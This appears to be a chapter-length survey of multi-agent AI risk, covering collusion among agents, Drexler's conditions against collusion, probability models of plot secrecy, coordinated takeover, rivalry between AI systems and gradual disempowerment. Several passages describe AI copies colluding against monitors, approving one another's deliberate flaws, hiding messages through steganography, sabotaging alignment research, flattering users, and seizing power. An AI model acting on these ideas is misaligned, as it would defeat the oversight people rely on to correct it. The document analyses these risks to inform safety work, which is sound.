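*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. *Miscoordination* happens when agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Two crane agents at a port might both want to unload a ship quickly, yet each waits for the other to move first. *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when the agents of two shipping lines each block a berth to keep the other out. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate even though people wanted them to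 compete. The pricing agents of two terminals might both keep their fees high.

Miscoordination and conflict among AI systems can do a lot of damage, but they also make it harder for those systems to act together against people. Training agents to cooperate better may therefore reduce both problems but make collusion easier.

This meaning of collusion is wider than the one that matters for a takeover. The two terminals' owners may be happy with the high fees, since only their customers lose. In a takeover, the agents would have to cooperate against the people responsible for them, as when a checking agent approves false records. The agents don't need a secret agreement in either case. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying any intent. The pricing agents would be colluding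 in this sense even if each had only learned that the other matches its fee cuts.

A group of agents can also have abilities that none of its members has. Suppose one port agent can read the guards' rota, another can issue gate passes and a third can book lorries. Together they could steal a container, though none of them could do it alone. A developer that tested each agent separately would find nothing alarming. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers do test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact.

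Hammond and colleagues think that groups can have new goals too, which they call *emergent agency*. Suppose two terminals each use a pricing agent whose goal is that terminal's profit. If a third terminal opens with lower fees, both agents may undercut it until it closes and then raise their fees again. An outsider could predict what the pair will do by treating it as one agent that wants high fees, although nobody gave either agent that goal. Critch's Production Web applies a similar idea to a whole economy. Emergent agency means that people can't establish what a group will do by checking that each member has a harmless goal, but it doesn't show that groups of agents will usually come to want power.

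### Drexler's case for many systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can safely use many untrustworthy AI systems by having them check one another. He had the idea by about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He argued that people want AI to perform tasks, and that separate systems can perform separate tasks, even at a superhuman level.

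Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) describes how this could work for a large project. Suppose a port wants to build a new terminal. Several AI systems compete to propose designs and criticise one another's proposals. People choose a design, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then do the work in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while other systems track the spending and report to the port's managers. Human organisations already work like this, and they achieve things that no employee could alone.

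The obvious objection is that the systems might agree to deceive the managers. Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that a designer can change:

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Effect of an informer | The others can carry on | One informer ruins the plan |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
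| Communication | Any two systems can exchange messages | Messages pass only through a few channels |
| Decisions | The systems meet repeatedly and see what the others did | Each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | Every system knows the situation | Each lacks information about the others |

The fifth condition works the same way among people. If two auditors check each other's accounts every month, one can overlook a mistake in January and expect a favour in February. If a new copy of an AI auditor does each check instead, with no memory of earlier checks, it can't return a past favour and has no reason to expect a future one.

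In the terminal project, a system that hid a flaw in its proposed design would need every critic to stay silent. It might not know which systems the critics were, what they had been told to look for, or how to signal to them. Drexler thought developers would want most of these arrangements anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

He was arguing against people who thought that highly capable systems would always collude, so he needed to show only that some arrangements would prevent it. An arrangement that fails does not refute him, but how much protection against collusion there is in practice depends on which arrangements companies build.

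Drexler's conditions applied to systems that answer questions, with designers who control what information each system receives. AI agents now often work on long tasks, keep notes and send one another messages, and a company may run thousands of copies of the same model. Each of these changes makes collusion easier.

Someone must also have the authority to impose the safer conditions. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that have agreed on shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. A single organisation can choose different models as critics and cut the communication channels between them, but nobody can do that for agents on the open internet. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing for the checks inside one AI company than for an economy of agents with different owners.

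### How long a plot could stay secret

Drexler argues, in part, that a conspiracy becomes more fragile as more agents join it. If *n* agents know about a conspiracy and each independently has a probability *p* of exposing it, it stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The table shows this probability when *p* is 1%.

| Who knows about the plot | Chance that it stays secret |
|---|---|
| 100 agents that decide independently | 37% |
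| 700 agents that decide independently | About 0.1% |
| 700 agents in ten groups, each made up of copies that decide alike | 90% |
| 700 copies that all decide alike | 99% |

For 700 independent agents to have even odds of keeping the secret, each would have to be about ten times less likely to expose it. If all 700 are copies that decide alike, they are no more likely to expose it than one agent. Safety depends on the number of independent decisions, so a company that adds another thousand copies of the same monitor may gain almost no safety.

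The most important assumption is that one informer is enough to stop the plot. People would have to receive the report, believe it and still be able to act on it. If they act only after five agents have reported the plot, it goes unstopped about 17% of the time with 700 independent agents and more than 99% of the time with 100.

The managers might have good reason to wait for more reports. Suppose each of the 700 agents also has a 1% chance of reporting a plot when none exists. The managers would receive about seven reports whether or not there was a plot, so they could not use the number of reports to judge whether one existed. They would need evidence they could check, such as a record of the messages between the plotters. Christiano's 2021 story has the same difficulty, since its watchdogs always find something frightening to report.

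The calculation also assumes that every agent has to know about the plot. If five agents out of 700 can carry it out alone, and the rest never learn of it, the plot stays secret 95% of the time. This is why Drexler wanted arrangements in which a plot fails unless every agent takes part.

The longer a plot lasts, the more likely it is to be exposed. In the table, each agent has only one chance to inform, but a real plot might last for months. If a group of identical copies has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot each week, the plot has only a 59% chance of staying secret for a year.

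Real agents fall between full independence and perfect agreement. Copies of a model can behave differently if they have different instructions or have seen different documents, and most models choose their words partly at random. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text through similar training methods, so nobody can work out the effective number of independent decisions by counting agents or even companies.

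### What AI systems could offer one another

In the secrecy calculation, whether a system informs on the others is a matter of chance. Yudkowsky objects that highly intelligent systems would choose whether to inform, and would all see that they do better by cooperating with one another. He thinks it is arrogant for people to expect that they could successfully set twenty much smarter systems against one another.

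AI systems could collude without sharing a goal. Suppose two systems have unrelated goals, and people may soon switch both of them off. Each would prefer to join the other in getting rid of the people, and then have an even chance of controlling the world, than to be switched off. This reasoning would fail if their goals were exact opposites, because each would then be indifferent between that gamble and being switched off. But goals chosen independently would almost never be exact opposites.

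People could try to make informing more attractive by offering a reward. Suppose an AI values complete control of the future at 100, being switched off at 0, and the promised reward at 10. Two AI systems are considering a plot that has an 80% chance of giving each of them half the world. The plot is worth 40 to each, so neither informs. If ten systems have to share the world, the same plot is worth only 8 to each, so informing is better.

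A promise to an AI works only if the AI believes people will keep it. People also can't tell whether an AI that accepts an offer will honour it. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI systems could predict one another's reasoning well enough to make reliable deals, and that people understand the systems too poorly to take part.

Copies of one model may not have to split the gains. If ten copies have the same goal, and it is met no matter which of them achieves it, success is worth the full 100 to each. The plot is then worth 80 to every copy, far more than the reward. The copies can also predict one another without communicating, since each can work out what it would do in the other's place. A copy that checks another copy's work might recognise a deliberate flaw and approve it.

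Carlsmith notes that even copies of the same AI system might not be on the same side, because each could want power for itself, as clones of a ruthless egoist would. Training may or may not produce such goals, and he thinks copies are more likely than other AI systems to share long-term goals.

Drexler addressed the problem of copies by treating any number of them as a single source of information. He proposed using different systems as designers and critics, and limiting copies' messages and denying them a shared clock to make it hard for them to coordinate on anything new. Investigators could also repeatedly restart a copy from a saved state and question it in different ways. To deceive them, the copy would have to keep its answers consistent without knowing what it had said in the other sessions.

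Limiting messages between agents is hard because an agent can hide a message inside ordinary text, for example by choosing between two words that mean the same thing. Researchers call this *steganography*, and Hammond and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both include it among the risks from groups of agents.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky allowed that people might keep fairly weak AI systems from cooperating, but asked how this would help if somebody built stronger ones six months later. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could help people build strong defences before then. He also pointed out that perfecting one well-behaved AI would not be enough, because a careless or malicious group could still build a dangerous one. Neither has shown how long those defences would take to build. Drexler's conditions are more likely to work while AI is near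 human level, because Yudkowsky's argument depends on systems that can predict one another far better than people can predict them.

### What a coordinated takeover requires

In an essay written after his 2021 report, Carlsmith distinguishes *unilateral* power-seeking, which needs only one AI, from *multilateral* power-seeking, which needs several. Multilateral power-seeking can be coordinated or uncoordinated. If a monitoring AI knowingly approves another AI's attempt to steal money, the two are coordinating, even if they have not communicated. An uncoordinated case would be one company's AI rebelling, followed by a second company's AI rebelling for its own reasons while people are using it to stop the first.

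Whether a takeover involves one AI system or many depends partly on how copies are counted. Carlsmith suggests treating every running copy of a model as a separate AI. By that rule, thousands of agents on one company's computers are thousands of AI systems, even if they all have the same goal. However, if one copy escapes and then copies itself, he leans toward calling the result unilateral, because the loss of control began with a single AI. For most purposes, the label matters less than whether the copies can communicate, are inclined to cooperate and are likely to be misaligned together.

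A coordinated takeover takes more explaining than a takeover by a single AI. Every AI whose help is essential has to be misaligned, and they all have to be able to coordinate. Each also has to gain from taking part, even though sharing power leaves it with less than it would have alone. There also has to be a reason they chose this alliance over others, including one in which people kept a real share of power.

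Carlsmith compares the question of whether AI systems would collude to asking why a group of psychopaths doesn't get together to steal from a man called Bob. Laws are part of the reason, but organising the theft would also take effort, each thief would get only a fraction of Bob's things, and they have no particular reason to choose Bob. Humanity differs from Bob in that people can switch off or retrain all of the AI systems, which gives the systems a reason to target humanity in particular.

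If AI systems don't coordinate a takeover, something else has to explain why so many would rebel at about the same time. If the rebellions are years apart, people can deal with each one before the next. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster could give many systems an opportunity at once, as in Part II of *What failure looks like*. A single AI's open attempt to take over could do the same. Other systems might join it in the hope of a share of the power, or act quickly because they expect people to tighten security if the attempt fails. The rebels could then end up cooperating without having planned to.

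These extra requirements make a coordinated takeover less likely if they are independent of one another. But copies of one model may meet several of these requirements at once. If the model is misaligned, all its copies are too, and they will probably have similar goals and be able to predict one another easily.

Carlsmith also describes how relying on powerful AI systems to prevent takeover by a single system makes collusion more dangerous. He thinks it may well be possible to avoid a world in which one superintelligent AI can easily defeat everyone, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems keeping it in check. People who rely on those systems are exposed if the systems team up with the one they are supposed to restrain, or stop following instructions.

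People could leave some of the checking to systems without long-term goals, which would have less reason to join a plot. Looking for a hidden weakness in a program, for example, does not require such goals. People could also use ordinary software whose behaviour they can verify. Carlsmith still expects us to reach a situation where people would permanently lose power if the restrictions on AI systems failed and enough of those systems chose to rebel.

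### Whether rivals would fight each other first

If AI systems have incompatible goals, each threatens the others as well as humanity. For example, a system whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips can't achieve it if a rival fills the world with pencils. Some writers conclude that AI systems would attack or betray one another long before they could take over. Even a new version of the same AI could be a rival if its developers had changed its goals.

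An AI that aims to take over has to decide when to act, because it becomes stronger while it waits but more rivals appear. As a rough model, its chance of ending up in control is its chance of defeating people divided by the number of AI systems, including itself, that would then fight for control. Suppose it starts alone, with a 1% chance of defeating people that doubles every year. If the number of systems grows by half each year, then after four years its chance of defeating people is 16% and there are about five contenders, so its overall chance is about 3% and it does better to wait. If the number triples each year, there are 81 contenders after four years and its overall chance falls to 0.2%, so it does better to act at once, even though it would almost certainly lose.

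In the second case, people would see a series of failed attacks, each of which could serve as a warning. Weak systems might also report stronger ones to gain people's trust. But the model assumes that every system has an equal chance in the final fight and that none can form a lasting alliance. Alliances between systems with different goals are fragile because each ally has a reason to strike first. Copies with the same goal don't have this problem, and neither would systems that could reliably inspect one another's programs.

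The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in their draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, model a fight between the first two AI systems able to take over. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to prepare a defence in time. The first wins if

*attack time < lag + defence time*

where the lag is how much later the second system started. If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the second system started 60 days later, the first is almost certain to win. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is only 15, the second has its defence ready after 18 days and survives. The length of the takeoff drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both systems.

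Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting the first system to win, because its rivals could be months behind and an attack could take days. Attackers also have an advantage in computer security when both sides spend little. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender can afford to find nearly all of the flaws, most attacks fail, so the advantage may shift towards defence as spending grows.

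The model leaves out people, who might detect and disable the first system before it attacks. It also assumes that both systems seek power and that a successful attack permanently disables an unprepared rival. Within those limits, it shows why rivalry between AI systems may not protect people for long. One system could defeat the other, and people would then face a single dominant system, the threat that having many systems was supposed to prevent.

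### If one system in ten is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think people would probably be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. They imagine each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it shares humanity's values. If a single system comes to dominate, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large population of systems, about a tenth would be aligned. People might also survive by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

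The same assumption can be applied to ten systems whose chances are independent. At least one of them is aligned with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that all ten are aligned is one in ten billion. Whether ten systems are safer than one therefore depends on how many of them have to be aligned to keep people safe:

| Aligned systems needed out of ten | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
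| At least 1 | 65% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% |
| All 10 | 0.00000001% |

If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, people should prefer ten systems to one when one or two aligned systems among the ten would be enough, but should prefer the single system when three or more would be needed.

One aligned system out of ten might be enough if it only has to expose a plot that people can still stop, but not if any of the other nine could release an engineered disease before anyone could respond. In that case, adding systems increases the danger even when alignment usually works. If each system independently had a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were aligned would be only about 35%.

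Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the systems might also fight for a long time and harm people in the process. They say that if such conflict were likely enough, the one-time gamble on a single system could be safer.

The 65% figure also assumes that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If one company trains a model and runs ten copies of it, either all ten are aligned or none is, so the chance that any is aligned falls back to 10%. The chance could be almost as low with ten companies that use the same training method, since a flaw in the method would affect all of their systems.

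## Gradual disempowerment without power-seeking AI, 2025 and 2026

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can lose control to AI that does what its users ask. Its thesis is that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could permanently leave people unable to command resources or influence what happens, without a sudden jump in ability or an AI that tries to seize power. If so, counting aligned and misaligned systems matters less. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

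### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. All three also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

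A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because she earns wages too. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for more than a century. People therefore do most of the economy's work and consume most of what it produces.

Governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and avoid angering too many of them. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep them on his side. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so need taxes less. Citizens of those states tend to have less say in government.

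Culture, in the paper's broad sense, includes beliefs, customs and art. Ideas need people to spread them, which limits how harmful they can become. A sect that forbids its members to eat, for example, will soon have no one left to spread its beliefs.

AI could remove the need for people in all three. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. But AI may eventually do nearly all mental work, including deciding what the other machines should do. Employers would have strong reasons to use it, because a company can copy an AI worker in minutes and pays no payroll tax or minimum wage for it. Expectations could speed up the change. If students think AI will replace translators within ten years, fewer will study languages, and translation agencies will have to rely on AI even if it isn't quite good enough.

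A state that taxes AI companies and runs automated police would need its citizens much less. It could also predict protests and break them up early. AI can already write, recommend and pass on cultural material, so ideas might spread because they suit machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies adopt the same personality. The harm was small, but the personality spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

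### Richer workers with less bargaining power

People could lose influence while becoming better off. Suppose a country's output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 10%. The number of workers stays the same, and the government taxes all income at 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour income | 60 | 100 |
| All other income | 40 | 900 |
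| Tax that workers pay | 18 of 30 | 30 of 300 |

Workers are two-thirds richer than before, but their share of all income has fallen from more than half to a tenth. If they had all refused to pay tax before, the government would have lost 60% of its revenue. Now it would lose 10%, which it could probably manage without. Companies that want to sell more will also focus less on what workers buy.

Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. People still have plenty of money, but they have less say in what the economy produces. *Absolute* disempowerment means they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. This could happen if AI companies outbid them for things in fixed supply. If the price of land rose tenfold along with output, workers whose income had risen by two-thirds could afford only a sixth as much land as before, though films and medical advice might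 be almost free.

In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by economists, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages then collapse before AI can do everything. Rising wages therefore would not show that workers were safe, and a government that waited for pay to fall might have very little time left to respond.

The effect on workers depends heavily on who receives the other 900. If they own a quarter of the country's capital throughout, their total income rises from 70 to 325, and their share falls from 70% to about a third, a large drop that still leaves them with considerable influence. Critics of the thesis have focused on this point.

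### How losses in one domain spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people's influence in one of the three domains would protect them in the others. For example, if the economy stopped serving people, voters might not be able to get the government to step in.

Influence from one domain of society, such as the economy, can harm other domains as easily as help them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public attitudes and government policy. Companies that earn most of their money from AI could do the same to prevent limits on AI.

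Their second reason is that fixing a problem in one area can worsen problems in another. In the example above, suppose the government takes half of the 900 and divides it among the workers, leaving their wages untaxed. They now have 550, more than nine times what they started with, but 450 of it, or 82%, comes from the state. The workers now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so it matters far more whether the government continues to serve them.

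Incentives in all three domains encourage greater reliance on AI, even without coordination. Companies want cheaper labour, governments fear falling behind other countries, and lonely people want companions who are always available.

Much of the argument depends on this last reason. Without it, the links between domains could just as well preserve the fairly good starting conditions. For example, wealthy voters can elect governments that protect their wealth. The case for a downward spiral therefore depends on strong pressure to replace people nearly everywhere, and Kulveit and colleagues describe that pressure without estimating its strength.

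### The difference from Christiano and Critch

In Part I of Christiano's account, AI systems pursue measurable targets that leave out what people care about, and in the catastrophic versions they also seek power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on neither the flawed targets nor the power-seeking. It is closer to Critch's Production Web, in which automated companies end up trading with each other and ignoring people, but it applies the reasoning to governments and culture too. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out as a result. In 2021 his figure for a similar outcome was at least 10%.

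Unlike a takeover by a power-seeking AI, gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI is aligned with its user. Suppose a shipping company asks its AI how to cut costs, and the AI recommends replacing the last 200 dispatchers. The company then asks for help opposing a tax on automation, and the AI runs the campaign well. Meanwhile, a newspaper's AI writes the articles that readers are most likely to click on, and a ministry's AI drafts whatever rules the minister requests. None of these systems deceives its user or pursues goals of its own. The dispatchers may have loyal AI assistants too, but those assistants can't restore the company's need for their labor.

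Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Whether they are right about alignment depends partly on what "aligned" means. An AI that really protected humanity's long-term interests would, almost by definition, refuse to help disempower humanity. Their thesis is about AI that meets a lower standard and does what its developer or user wants without doing anything terrible.

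### Cowen's response

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen called the gradual disempowerment argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply.

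Cowen's main argument was that he saw no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans. A single person today would have almost no bargaining power if society united against him, but this hardly ever happens to anyone except serious criminals, because other people don't collude enough to exploit him. Chinese and American AI systems also seem unlikely to cooperate much, so Cowen thought "checks and balances forever" was the more likely outcome.

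The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a worldwide plot by AI systems, so the collusion argument would be a good reply only to someone who expected one. If every shipping company replaces its dispatchers to save money, the dispatchers lose their jobs even if the companies never coordinate. More decentralised AI might speed this up by making competition fiercer. Cowen's lone individual has no power on his own, but he belongs to a group that society still needs. Employers compete for people like him and politicians want their votes, which protects him.

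Cowen's question about control is harder to dismiss. No one steers the world economy now, and many people have no influence on their governments. But the gradual disempowerment thesis is about how well institutions serve people, and that could get much worse even if nobody was ever in charge. His point about ownership is the strongest part of his response, because people who own AI don't need to sell their labour to have influence.

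### Whether people with honest AI advisers would stop it

A more detailed criticism comes from *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. According to the notes, if developers solve alignment, people will have AI advisers that are better than any human expert and tell them the truth. An adviser could warn people that a policy will leave them powerless in twenty years. They could then invest in AI companies, vote to tax them or support rules that keep humans in charge of important decisions.

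The critic also argues that a gradual problem gives people time, which suggests leaving most of the work until later. Researchers have to prepare for a sudden takeover in advance because it may be obvious only when it is too late. Once gradual disempowerment has begun, people will understand it much better and will have more capable AI to help them with it.

Investing may help people less than they expect. Many fast-growing companies are private, so most savers cannot buy their shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on a government that enforces it, and people who live entirely on investments have no wages to fall back on if they lose them.

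People also need to be able to act together on an honest warning. Each of Critch's company boards would prefer a general slowdown but still gains by going faster. The critic thinks coordination would be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and governments can regulate companies. That is plausible for a danger that everyone recognises, but less so if people become attached to their AI companions or come to believe that handing decisions to AI is progress, because they may then not want to be warned.

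The advice to wait is the weakest part of the criticism. People can respond later only if they still have the votes, money and skills to do so, and the thesis is about losing those things. Waiting would be safer if governments first agreed what to measure and how far it could fall before they acted.

### Whether the result would be rule by a few people

The same critic's stronger objection is that even if wages disappear, AI systems don't automatically own anything. By default, their earnings go to the people who own them. Presidents and chief executives would still hold their positions, and with aligned AI they would see any threat to their power coming. A small number of people would then control nearly everything, while the rest lost their influence. The critic accepts that this could happen without anyone plotting a coup, but guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved and all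 humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

If the objection is right, most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is not an AI takeover in the sense used here, because people would still make the most important decisions. The outcome could be just as bad for everyone else, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to treat them well, whoever runs it.

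Defenders of the thesis answer that people can keep formal power but lose real control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not decide how to spend the money it collects. A future president might similarly approve thousands of documents a day that AI systems had written for other AI systems. Those systems would probably serve the institution rather than the president, since neither the public nor the other branches of government would want so many AI systems loyal only to one person.

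The example is weaker than it looks because it took open conflict to reduce the power of English kings. Parliament fought Charles I in a civil war and had him executed, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. If AI systems had to remove leaders from power in the same way, the result would look much more like an ordinary takeover by power-seeking AI.

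The critic also doubts that AI would stay somewhat misaligned without seeking power, which is the condition under which gradual disempowerment is most distinctive. Millions of very capable AI systems would be researching alignment for years. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, AI would become steadily safer. If they sabotaged the work, people would face the familiar problem of power-seeking AI. Partial misalignment could still last if people didn't want it fixed. The critic sketches such a world, with about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer flattering assistants to truthful ones, and many decide that it's fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. Those who object use less AI and fall behind. Working through this scenario left the critic more persuaded than expected.

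Together, these arguments make the disempowerment of ordinary people look considerably more likely than that of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why a government might stop needing dispatchers and shop assistants, but they say much less about how the last few hundred powerful people would lose control of systems that follow their instructions.

### Conflict and resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out how people react. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, and the society they describe slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies have strikes, protest movements and political parties, which can slow a technology down or change who controls it.

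The belief that AI is about to make people powerless could cause a political upheaval years before AI can do so. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". It would resemble a bank run, in which a bank fails because its customers believe it will and all withdraw their money.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do propose countermeasures, including taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable a forbidden use of AI is, the harder companies will try to get around the rules. But Jedlička is right that they don't explain when resistance succeeds, though he doesn't forecast that either. Resistance might preserve people's influence, or it might lead governments to automate their police sooner. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that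 the outcome would be better.

### What firms' use of AI and employment data show

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking gradual disempowerment directly by measuring labour's share of output, AI's share, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest measuring how much popular culture AI produces and how complicated laws have become. The available evidence covers only small parts of what they propose to measure.

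In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The results help show how widely AI has spread, but a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts as a user just like a firm that has handed over decisions by letting AI choose its suppliers and set its prices. Surveys of workers have the same limitation. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites estimates that nearly half of American workers use AI, but most of them could presumably still do their jobs without it.

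For their own study of employment, the three Stanford economists used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could do.

Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers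 had no comparable gap.

Employment among young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people use it mainly to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

Higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the hiring boom in technology could also explain the gap. But it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. However, it shrank when they accounted for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean something else is affecting graduates, or that AI affects them most because it is good at what universities teach.

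The data also have problems. Some differences between more and less exposed occupations predate ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. It dates these effects from 2022, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so AI chatbots can't explain anything that happened much earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

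The lack of widespread job losses counts against gradual disempowerment already being far along. The figures for young workers fit one of its early steps, in which firms stop investing in people because they expect AI to do the work. If firms hire few junior staff now, there will be fewer experienced people in twenty years who could take the work back. However, the study counts jobs and doesn't measure labour's share of output or who makes decisions. For now, AI also seems to be making some experienced workers more valuable.

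### What people hand over to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to measuring influence. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the study appeared, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

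The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Relying on AI does not by itself make someone disempowered. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still go where she wants. Since the researchers can't usually see what a user really values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user asking it to make one personal decision after another.

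One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was a distorted view of reality, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it.

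The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

These figures could be too high or too low. The rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, it could still rate a conversation "severe" when a person would have rated it "moderate". The figures could also miss users who regretted taking advice but never came back to say so. The data cover only one week of use of one company's consumer chatbot, so they don't show how people use AI in ministries or boardrooms.

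Sharma and colleagues distinguish this kind of disempowerment from the structural kind described in the 2025 thesis. A man who lets a chatbot write his messages can write the next one himself, but he has no such choice if employers and officials have stopped needing anything from him. The two kinds might be connected through competition, though the study did not test this. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, and the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI suggests, important work could stop reflecting human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

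It found that users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, based on feedback sent to Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations also rose over that period, especially after May 2025, though the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. A developer that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, and a developer that trains its chatbot to avoid the problem may lose customers to a more flattering rival.

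## Detailed takeover stories and the line between one system and many, 2019 to 2025

Between 2019 and 2025 several writers described takeovers step by step, some specifying companies, dates and numbers of copies. In stories this detailed, the three routes combine. People gradually hand over work, copies of an AI cooperate against them, and one system often ends up in charge. The stories also raise the question of whether 300,000 copies of one model are one system or 300,000 colluding agents, which more general accounts can leave open.

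### A single winner in a slow takeoff

In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slow takeoff but argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano had compared the future to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo thought that a great power in that era could have conquered the world if its technology had been thirty years ahead of everyone else's. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster speed, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

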